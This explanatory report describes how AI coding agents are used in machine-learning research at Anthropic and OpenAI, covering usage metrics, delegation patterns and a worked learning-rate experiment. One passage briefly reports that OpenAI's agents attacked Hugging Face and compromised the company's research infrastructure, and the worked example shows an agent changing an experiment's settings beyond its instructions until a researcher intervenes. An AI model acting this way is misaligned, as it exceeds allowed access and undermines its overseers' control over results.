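# How machine-learning research groups work with AI coding agents

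## What does it mean to direct a coding agent in machine-learning research?

Machine-learning researchers look for better ways to build, train and test computer models that learn from data. Nearly all of this work involves writing code. To test an idea about training a language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, a researcher needs a program that implements it, time on expensive chips to run the program, and a way to interpret the results. Until 2025, people typed almost all of that code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, software agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, which develops Claude, while its engineers direct and review the work.

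### What a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a written instruction by reading and editing files, running commands and reacting to the results over many steps. The model alone only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or starting a test, and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's own agent, Claude Code, gathers context, acts, checks the results and repeats this cycle as often as the task requires. A question about existing code may only require gathering context, while fixing a bug usually takes several full cycles.

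Older tools leave more of this to the person. Code completion suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. A chatbot can write a longer passage on request, but the programmer has to copy it into a file, run it and paste any error message back. In its glossary for Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes an agent by its ability to change files and run commands while the user watches, redirects it or leaves it alone.

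Some systems go further and run almost a whole project by themselves. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another for 800 cumulative hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Everyday research use is mostly more modest and is human-directed, meaning that a person sets the goal and can step in, and the agent does some or all of the steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, from an automated AI researcher. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built the intern, and it aims to have the researcher by March 2028.

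Delegation means giving a task to an agent, and full delegation means accepting the result with little or no checking. The work takes place in sessions, each a continuous exchange between a person and an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical session contains about four prompts from the person, each of which sets off around ten actions by the agent. An intervention is a correction or new instruction given while the agent is working on a task. An agent can also start subagents, which do part of the job within the same session and report only to the agent that started them.

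### One small project from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new learning-rate schedule helps a small language model. The project and its numbers are invented, but the steps are ordinary. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each batch of text, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. A schedule changes that rate during training. The researcher's current script lowers it along half a cosine wave, so after a fraction *x* of training, the rate is peak × ½(1 + cos π*x*). The new schedule holds the rate at its peak for the first 80% of training, then lowers it in a straight line to zero, at peak × 5(1 − *x*).

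The researcher raised the question after reading that schedules of this shape do well on large models. Before any code exists, the researcher also has to decide what counts as helping. The score will be validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not see in training; lower is better. Runs of the same program with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the model's starting state and the order of its data) end with slightly different scores, so a single run of each schedule would prove little. The two schedules may also work best at different peak rates, so the researcher plans eighteen runs, with three peak rates and three seeds for each schedule.

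Short runs make this practical. programmerraja.is-a.dev's *Autoresearch*, a developer's guide to a small codebase for experiments of this kind, describes a script that trains a model for exactly five minutes and then prints its validation score and memory use. Eighteen such runs take an hour and a half on one chip.

The researcher types: "Add a learning-rate schedule that holds the peak rate for 80% of the run, then lowers it linearly to zero. Compare it with the current cosine schedule at these three peak rates, three seeds each, five minutes per run. Change nothing else. Report validation bits per byte for every run."

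The agent looks for where the script sets the learning rate. It finds that the script measures progress in training steps, against a planned total that a five-minute run will never reach, so the final decline in the learning rate would never begin. It changes the measure to elapsed time for both schedules, writes the new function, prints the rate at several points to check the shape of the curve, and starts a trial run of a few seconds. The trial fails because of a missing setting, and the agent fixes it. The researcher spends a few minutes reading the changed lines, then tells the agent to go ahead.

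During the runs, the agent watches the logs. In one run with the new schedule, at the highest peak rate, the model's error rises sharply and never recovers. The agent lowers that peak rate for the new schedule only and restarts the run. The researcher sees the change and types, "Use the same three peaks for both schedules. Record the failed run as a failure." This one-line instruction is an intervention. Without it, readers of the report would not have learned that the new schedule is less stable at high rates.

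When the runs finish, the agent gathers the scores, draws the curves and writes a summary. The new schedule averages 1.016 bits per byte and the cosine schedule 1.021, each at its best peak learning rate, so the agent writes in its draft that the new schedule is better. The researcher notices that runs differing only in their seed vary by as much as 0.004, and asks the agent to run five more seeds of each schedule at its best rate. Fifty minutes later, the gap has shrunk from 0.005 to 0.003.

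The next step depends on facts outside the project folder. A test on a model ten times larger would occupy many chips for two days, other people want those chips, and some past gains on small models disappeared at larger scale. The researcher decides to run one larger comparison and has the agent draft a note to the team with the results, including the failed run.

### Six phases of research work

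A project like this one fits a classification that Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, proposed in June 2026. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho list more than sixty AI research tasks and group them into six phases. They modelled the list on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. They made their tasks narrower because O\*NET's entries for computer research scientists are too broad to show which parts of AI research machines have taken over.

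| Phase | What it covers | In the schedule project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to start, what to continue, where resources go | Picking the question; paying for a larger test |
| Design | Research ideas and technical specifications | Two schedules, three peak rates, three seeds |
| Build | Code and datasets | The new schedule in the training script |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Eighteen short runs, one of which failed |
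| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Comparing the gap with the spread between seeds |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The note to the team |

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (end to end with little or no human involvement). A 2 means the AI assists while a person leads most of the work and reviews everything, and a 4 means the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request under a person's supervision. The schedule project would score about 4 for building and 1 or 2 for deciding. Denain and colleagues call their ratings subjective. They drew up the task list from earlier literature and brainstorming, so it may omit everyday work that researchers don't think to name. They also concede that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list of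 human tasks would miss.

OpenAI has already used this classification, sorting its researchers' agent use into the six phases by counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This method gives more weight to phases that involve more text. A training script can run to thousands of tokens, while the decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence, or be made in a conversation that no tool records.

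### Planning decisions and execution decisions

In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, and agents made about 80% of the execution decisions.

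Planning and execution decisions both occur in every phase. Comparing the schedules at three peak rates was a planning decision within design, and the layout of the results table was an execution decision within analysis. The response to the failed run is harder to classify. Lowering one peak rate was meant to get the runs to finish, which looks like execution, but it also changed what the comparison could show, which makes it planning. Percentages of this kind therefore depend partly on how the classifying model separates planning from execution, and the borderline decisions can be the ones that matter most to a result.

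Good planning decisions require research judgment, which many researchers call research taste. It is the skill of choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort. Anthropic counts it among the things that people "for now" still do better than its models.

### From chat windows to several agents at once

The present way of working developed over about eighteen months. From 2023, people at Anthropic used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into text editors. In February 2025 the company released Claude Code as a limited research preview. According to the launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the tool could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send changes to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In early testing, it finished some tasks in one pass that would have taken a person 45 minutes or more.

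By the second half of 2025, such help was routine at Anthropic. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that 55% of the engineers and researchers surveyed in August used Claude every day to find and fix errors in code. By then, Claude Code took about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. Stronger models followed in the autumn. In a January 2026 blog post about programming in general, the software developer Simon Willison called the arrival of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 an "inflection point", after which much harder coding problems came within reach (Willison, 2026).

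Habits changed faster in some places than in others. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, still used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used them daily, and a growing number of people in the research organisation ran four or more at once, counting subagents.

### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn about this work from surveys, usage data, interviews and randomised trials. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the agents they study.

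Surveys, in which people report on their own work, are a common source of estimates of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what one researcher achieves in a given time. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, partly to learn things that could not be found in logs, such as how much of their work they would never have done without Claude. But respondents also had to compare their current productivity with that of a year earlier, and memory and enthusiasm both bias such answers. Some respondents may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others light checking.

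Usage data are the tools' own records of sessions, tokens and running time. They do not depend on anyone's memory, but they measure activity rather than useful output. OpenAI expresses its agents' running time in agent-workdays of eight hours each, so an agent that spends eight hours retrying a broken command adds a full agent-workday to the total. Merged code is a closer measure of useful output. It is code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase, usually through a reviewed proposal called a pull request, but Anthropic warns that counting lines measures quantity over quality.

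Companies have a model read and label session transcripts to find out what the sessions were for and how they ended. When Anthropic compared its labels with automatic logs, the logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used that code. Its sample also covered users in many occupations, including lawyers and managers, so its averages are only a rough guide to machine-learning researchers.

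Usage data and surveys can each provide information the other lacks. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. Message logs don't record scientists' expectations, but a survey found that 98% of respondents thought AI would speed up discovery in their field.

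Interviews can help explain why people use agents as they do. Anthropic interviewed 53 of the employees who answered its survey, and one engineer explained that writing a good enough prompt could take longer than doing the job, because the agent lacked background the engineer knew from memory. Fifty-three interviews cannot establish how common this problem is, and employees may hold back complaints when talking to their employer about its main product.

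A randomised trial assigns at random which tasks people may do with AI and then compares how long the tasks take, so the result does not depend on who likes the tool or when they choose to use it. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, AI slowed experienced open-source developers down despite expectations of a speed-up, according to notes on a conference session from AI Engineer. The session also covered whether the developers were simply new to the tool. Anthropic raised a different objection, that the trial did not account for the skill people develop in choosing what to delegate. Trials also take months to run and publish, and by then the tools their participants used may be out of date.

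How fast an organisation's models improve depends on computing power as well as on researchers, so finishing tasks faster may not speed up progress by the same amount. OpenAI expects its overall pace of progress to lag behind growth in the amount of code it produces and the number of experiments it runs, because researchers will spend a growing share of their effort on tasks that agents cannot yet do.

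## How much of the work do agents do at the frontier laboratories?

Agents now do more work than people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, measured in lines of code or in hours. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for about three hours for every hour a person worked. But when Anthropic rated whole research tasks instead of code, it found that Claude led only about a quarter of the work.

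### OpenAI's two reports

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Most of its numbers come from usage data on coding agents, including OpenAI's own Codex. OpenAI also counted experiments, which it has tracked since January 2025, and posts in an internal channel where researchers ask for technical help. To estimate how often agents succeed, it had a model label the outcomes of sessions and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

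The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. OpenAI grouped its measures into inputs (such as agent use and its value relative to labour costs), process (research activity and researchers' own views) and outputs (such as lines of code changed and experiments run). The company also interviewed researchers and surveyed 101 people, according to a newsletter summary, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

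OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. The "median researcher" may therefore be an engineer who keeps the computing clusters running. This broad definition could raise or lower the figures, because infrastructure engineers probably write more code than scientists do, and project managers less. The usage data cover most agent use but not all, because the tools change quickly. If OpenAI starts counting a tool it previously missed, use will appear to grow.

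| Measure | September report (mid-August) | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Median daily use at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 (October) |
| Daily use by heavy users at list prices | Over $7,000 (90th percentile) | About $23,000 |
| Researchers who run four or more agents at once | Share rising | Over two thirds |

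### Running time and agents in parallel

OpenAI calculated the August ratio by dividing its agents' total running time by the hours of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human total. A ratio of 3.1 means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. That is roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock, three agents running for eight hours each, or twenty-five agents running for an hour each.

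The November figure of 5.7 is nearly double the earlier one, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI divided the first total by workdays of human labour and the second by the number of researchers. The Rundown AI also mentions an elevenfold increase in running time but gives no starting date.

An agent's running time is only a rough measure of how much work it does. In the learning-rate project described earlier, the agent spent most of its time watching logs. If waiting time is counted, a slow training run adds more agent-workdays than a quick one. A faster model that finishes the same task in half the time adds half as many.

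For its figures on parallel work, OpenAI recorded each researcher's daily peak, the largest number of agents, including subagents, running at the same moment. A researcher can reach a peak of four with one instruction if the agent that receives it starts three subagents to read different parts of a codebase, and the peak may last only a minute. The "two thirds" in the November report are researchers whose daily peaks averaged at least four, which would include someone who peaked at two agents on four days and twelve on the fifth.

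Even so, this is far more parallel work than is usual elsewhere. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex use inside and outside OpenAI and found that a little over 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point in a week. They also found that agents had displaced chatbots most among OpenAI's staff. By 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for people with personal accounts.

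The same data show how recent this change is. According to OpenAI, its median researcher generated 56 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. The multiple was 27 for its engineering department and 13 for its lawyers. These multiples are so high in large part because usage started low. A person who asks a chatbot a few questions a day generates a few pages of text, while an agent can generate hundreds of pages on one task.

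### Daily use at list prices

OpenAI measures its researchers' agent use in dollars by multiplying the tokens they use by its API prices, which are what outside developers pay to use its models in their own software. By this measure, the median researcher used a little over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. That figure is probably the 90th percentile, the level a tenth of researchers exceed, which was $7,000 a day in August.

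OpenAI does not pay these sums for its own use of agents. It runs its models on computers that it owns or rents, so an extra hour of agent work costs it electricity and time on chips, while the list price also has to cover profit and the cost of developing the model. Johnston and colleagues describe use inside the company as cheap at the margin and report no limits on its quantity. Chips that serve agents are unavailable for training models or serving paying customers, but the list price does not measure that cost. The dollar figure is useful for combining tokens from large and small models into one total that gives more weight to the expensive ones.

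That weighting also makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher's agents write 20 million tokens a day with a model that costs $10 per million, for a total of $200. If the researcher switches to a model that costs $30 per million and changes nothing else, the total rises to $600. The new model may do better work, but the agents have not done three times as much. Updates to the agent software can also raise every researcher's total without any change in their habits. For example, a new version might start subagents more readily or check its work twice.

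In OpenAI's chart, as Willison described it, median use was close to zero through February, rose to about $50 a day by April and $150 by June, and stayed almost flat into July. It then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the climb began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A fourfold rise within weeks, after a plateau, fits the arrival of a new model better than a gradual change in how people work.

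Another possible cause is the security trouble of that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. Teams then had to rebuild their workflows, and agents may have done some of that work.

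Use continued to grow into the autumn. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson estimated the growth rate with breakpoint fits, which divide a series at the dates where its growth changes and fit each part separately. The rise from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October is two doublings in about two months, which agrees with Emberson's result. But a rate measured over a short recent period is a weak basis for a forecast, especially if a single model release caused much of the growth.

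Median use at list prices also grew faster than running time. It quadrupled between the two reports, while running time rose by a factor of about 1.8, ignoring a change in how OpenAI calculated running time. An hour of agent work therefore seems to have become about twice as expensive at list prices. More expensive models would explain this, as would models that write more tokens per hour. The estimate is rough because it compares a median with an average.

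Agent use is so uneven that the difference between median and average matters. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,000 worth a day, roughly twelve times the median of about $600. The most active tenth of the organisation therefore accounted for more than twice as much use as the less active half. Among 100 researchers with those figures, the ten heaviest users would together use at least $70,000 a day, while the fifty lightest would use at most about $30,000. The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday compares totals for the whole organisation, so if running time is as uneven as spending, most members were well below it.

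### Anthropic's merged code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code, much of which is never merged. The broader estimate may be more relevant to a research group, because researchers write many scripts for a single experiment and then abandon them.

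Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative. Its system for attributing lines to Claude misses some of them, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated, so people typed less than 20%. The figure also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. The system credits Claude with a function whether an engineer specified it line by line in a prompt or Claude designed it alone.

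The second figure is the number of lines that each engineer merges per day. It stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic compares the present with 2021–2025 as a whole, a slightly higher baseline, since output was already rising in 2025.)

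A typical engineer in 2026 merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote 80% of the 2026 code, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the 2024 daily amount. Read literally, this means people write more code than before agents arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic employee who reported having written none for about five months. Much of the remainder probably comes from gaps in attribution and automatically generated code. If Claude's share were 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times the 2024 amount.

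On either assumption, most of Claude's code is in addition to what engineers used to produce, and some of it does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, and a company would rarely assign someone to it for that long. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how much of engineers' former work Claude has taken over.

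Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Agents may write longer code than people do for the same task, and code that takes little effort to write is easy to duplicate. Anthropic says that it does not reward employees for the number of lines they produce, which removes one reason to inflate the count. Even people within METR disagree about how large a productivity gain the eightfold rise implies, and some reject the personal estimate that their colleague Kwa has published.

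Code output has also risen sharply outside Anthropic. GitHub recorded about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Some of the rise at Anthropic therefore reflects the effect agents have on code counts everywhere.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development, not just coding, AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report this share alongside data on oversight and computing power. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into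 a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model rated them on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

In August, Claude led about 26% of the work under a person's supervision (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI and people collaborate, or higher. None was at level 5, the highest level.

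This result is compatible with Claude writing 80% of the merged code. Much research work produces no code, and an agent can write every line of a program while a person redirects it at each step, which would count as collaboration. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to interpret. A category counts as led by Claude only once its rating reaches 4. If many categories were rated just below 4 in February, a modest improvement in the agents could bring a large part of the work up to that level. Progress from level 2 to level 3 would not change the 26%.

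The ratings have two other weaknesses. Claude models both gathered the evidence and judged it, so an error in Claude's assessment of its own role could affect every category. The index also weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI, which could mean the time people spend now or the time a person would need without AI. These could give quite different percentages, because only the first gives a task less weight as agents take it over.

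Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August that had passed through a system that checks actions before agents carry them out. One task can involve many such decisions, so the count cannot be converted into tasks or hours.

### Two companies, few outside checks

OpenAI has called for rules that would require AI companies, itself included, to publicly track how far AI is automating their research. For now, companies choose what to publish. OpenAI emphasizes running time and dollars, while Anthropic emphasizes merged code and rated tasks, so readers cannot tell which company relies more on agents.

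Outsiders have seen some of the underlying data, under restrictions. METR had access to non-public information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The assessment was about how quickly research is accelerating, so it is not an audit of the shares given above.

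Findings from OpenAI and Anthropic also can't be generalised to Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic build and sell two of the best-known coding agents, and their employees can use new models before the public does. Johnston and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, call the company an unusually favourable setting for agents because its staff know the models well, share working methods and face no limits on use. They conclude that it does not represent the typical organisation today. A laboratory with fewer chips, or one that must buy access to a competitor's agent, would have reason to use agents less.

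### Activity that leads nowhere

OpenAI's figures for running time, tokens and dollars all include work that produced no useful result. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) proposes tracking how much of the work becomes a valid experiment, survives evaluation, changes the next research decision or ends up in a model. The wasted share could be large. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so people had to correct or abandon many of the others.

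The number of experiments is a slightly more direct measure of research. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began. But the company's computing power had grown considerably since 2025, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. Decisive and redundant experiments also count equally in this measure.

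These counts also leave out the time people spend writing instructions, reading changes and deciding whether to believe a result. In the learning-rate project, the researcher's request for more seeds made the result more trustworthy, but in usage data it would appear as a few dozen tokens followed by fifty minutes of agent work.

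## Which tasks do laboratory researchers hand over, and which do they keep?

Researchers at the frontier laboratories hand over most of their coding and troubleshooting and much of the work of monitoring experiments. They keep most decisions about what to study and which results to act on. The most detailed account of how people choose what to delegate is still Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own staff, published that December. Anthropic's best models when it ran the study were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Later reports from OpenAI and the Chinese developer MiniMax show how this division of work changed as agents improved.

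### Daily use and full delegation at Anthropic

Anthropic surveyed and interviewed its employees and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. In the survey, 55% of respondents used Claude every day for debugging, the most common daily use, while 42% used it daily to understand existing code and 37% to implement new features. They used it less often for high-level design and planning, data science, and front-end work (the parts of a program that users see). Anthropic thinks that people tended to keep design and planning for themselves, while data science and front-end tasks came up less often.

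Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Even someone with average use who could fully delegate 20% of their work would need to attend to about two thirds of what they did with Claude. Interviewees said they went back and forth with Claude and checked its output, especially on complex tasks and code that had to meet high standards.

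The 0–20% figure is imprecise because employees answering Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from five bands, each twenty percentage points wide. The lowest band covers both a person who could hand over nothing and one who could hand over a full day's work each week. Anthropic also asked whether each person's role was mainly research or engineering, but did not publish the delegation answers by role. Researchers who design training experiments may have answered quite differently from engineers who maintain products.

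The sample was also not random. Of the 132 respondents, 68 replied to posts in the company's Slack channels and 64 replied to direct messages from Anthropic, a 31% response rate for the direct messages. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. People with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to take part. Participants also gave their names, which may have discouraged criticism.

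### Six reasons to hand over a task

Anthropic grouped the interviewees' reasons for delegating under six headings. One was that the result is easy to verify, or at least much easier to check than to produce. For example, a researcher who wants a faster version of a function can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. A new test of whether a model is honest is harder to check, because working out whether it measures honesty may take longer than writing the questions.

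Interviewees also delegated tasks that have few connections to the rest of a project. For example, an agent needs little information about a model to write a program that turns its raw logs into a table. Changing the order of a model's training data may take fewer lines of code, but it is riskier because it can affect how a run restarts after a crash and whether new results are comparable with old ones.

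Researchers also delegated more readily when the stakes were low. One interviewee sent "throwaway debug or research code" straight to Claude but personally handled design problems and anything conceptually difficult. A script that draws one graph for one meeting does not have to be tidy, but if a one-off script miscalculates an experiment's score, the team may abandon a good idea.

Researchers hand over some tasks because they find them dull. Respondents estimated that 44% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves, and one interviewee was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was. Converting twenty sets of test questions to a common format is a typical dull task in research. This preference depends on the person's taste rather than the agent's ability, so better models may not change it. It can also lead researchers to delegate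 work they should do themselves. Reading several hundred of a model's answers is tedious, but a researcher who does it may notice a fault that doesn't show up in the average score.

Researchers also handed over tasks that were unfamiliar but simple. One interviewee knew little about Linux or Git, a system for tracking versions of code, and let Claude handle infrastructure problems, most of which weren't difficult. A common example among research teams was visualising data, which was often the purpose of their front-end work. Front-end work accounted for 7.5% of Claude Code use in Anthropic's alignment and safety team and 7.4% in its post-training team, which refines models after their initial training. Those were the highest shares in the company.

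People are worse at spotting mistakes in delegated work when they don't know the field. Some interviewees used Claude mainly outside their expertise to save time, while others kept to familiar work so that they fully understood what it was doing. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way" that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Delegating a chart is safer because the researcher can compare a few of its points with the data.

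Finally, researchers handed over a task only if asking for it was quicker than doing it. One interviewee said they probably wouldn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Changing one number in a settings file, for example, takes seconds by hand. Longer tasks can also take more time to ask for than to do if the researcher first has to explain a lot about the team's code.

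How a person words a request can make a task easier to hand over. In the learning-rate project, telling the agent to change nothing else made the task more self-contained, and asking for a score from every run made the result easier to check. Writing such instructions takes time, and the researcher must already have settled most of the design.

### What researchers kept

The people Anthropic interviewed consistently kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that required organisational context or taste. One delegated as much as possible, from new features to debugging, but usually kept "the high-level thinking and design". In the survey, respondents reported the smallest productivity gains in design and planning.

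Organisational context is information about the company that affects a decision but does not appear in the code. For example, the decision to run a two-day experiment on many chips may depend on who else needs the chips, what another team learned last month and which model is due for release. People share much of this in conversation, so an agent may have no access to it. A researcher could write it all down, but might have made the decision by the time they finished.

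Decisions that depend on taste are hard to check. An agent can propose ten research directions in a minute, but the team may need months to find out whether the one it chose was any good, and may never learn how the other nine would have turned out. People also disagree about how soon AI will make such decisions well, so Epoch AI divided the tasks that need taste more finely in its list of AI research tasks. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe (a set of methods and settings).

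People may also keep a decision because they want to control its consequences. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude could perhaps have made that decision too. The engineer's approval may have taken only a minute, but it determined whether the change reached a working system.

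### How the boundary moved during 2025

Many interviewees described the limits of what they delegated as a "moving target", and usage data support this. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9% between February and August 2025, and the share that involved implementing new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. Anthropic also estimated each task's complexity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. A typical task at 3.2 is fixing errors that occur when one piece of code loads another, and a typical task at 3.8 is building a caching system, which stores results for quick reuse.

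Better models are one explanation for the rise in planning, but there are others. Anthropic's sampling method can detect changes in the mix of tasks but not in the total amount of any one task. Claude Code was also new in February 2025. Someone who discussed a design with Claude in a chat window that month, then used Claude Code to make the changes, would have added no planning to these transcripts. If they had moved the whole conversation into Claude Code by August, the share of planning would have risen even if they did no more planning with AI. Planning how to structure a program is also very different from choosing what to research.

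People also delegated more as they gained experience. One engineer compared this with learning to trust Google Maps. The engineer first used it only for unknown routes, then for routes with an unfamiliar last mile, and eventually took whatever route it suggested for the daily commute. Similarly, the engineer first had Claude write code in an unfamiliar language, and later code the engineer could have written unaided. The comparison works less well for research decisions, because a driver discovers a wrong turn sooner than a researcher discovers a bad decision.

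The broad categories in these data can obscure research work. In August 2025, new features accounted for 54.6% of Claude Code use in Anthropic's pre-training team, which helps with the first and largest stage of training a model. Much of that use was for running extra experiments. A new feature may be a change to the training method that the team tests once and discards.

Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in September 2026, but the company rated no category of work as fully autonomous in its measurements that month. Researchers may still have accepted many individual results after barely checking them.

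### What OpenAI's researchers delegated in 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 report uses data from January to August, the months when agent use grew fastest. It uses Epoch AI's six phases to classify the tokens that OpenAI researchers' agents wrote. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, agents were writing more in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

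Epoch AI defines monitoring as watching training and test runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run working properly again. Several of the reasons people at Anthropic gave for delegating apply here. Watching a run is dull and can take all night, and many faults are easy to see in the logs. Agents also do it comparatively well. OpenAI estimated their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

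Monitoring includes small decisions. An agent that restores a failing run has to decide whether to restart it unchanged, lower the learning rate or remove some data. As researchers hand over more monitoring, they also hand over more of these decisions, some of which affect what an experiment can show.

Researchers at OpenAI seem to be giving agents technical questions that they used to ask colleagues. Several teams there held office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that took over those questions. OpenAI's staff reported that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, though the drop in requests does not prove that the agents' answers were good.

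This is a change from Anthropic's interviews a year earlier, in which one engineer said that Claude's lack of knowledge about the team's code was probably the biggest obstacle to using it. Agents that can search a company's code and documents themselves need less explanation from the user, which may partly explain the difference. The companies also differ in their tools and in how well they document their systems.

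Agents have begun to contribute to research ideas as well. According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report credited people with a sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. How much Codex contributed is unclear. It might have suggested a new line of research, or run an analysis a person requested and found an unexpected pattern in the results.

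The same interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. One researcher nevertheless had "no confidence" that their ideas would stay better than AI's. These views are compatible, because a researcher can reject most of an agent's suggestions today and still expect the next model's to be better.

### Why planning takes up few tokens

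Planning makes up a small share of OpenAI's data partly because OpenAI counted tokens, which gives more weight to phases that involve a lot of text. It counted only output tokens, the text that agents write, so the data omit even the instructions that researchers type.

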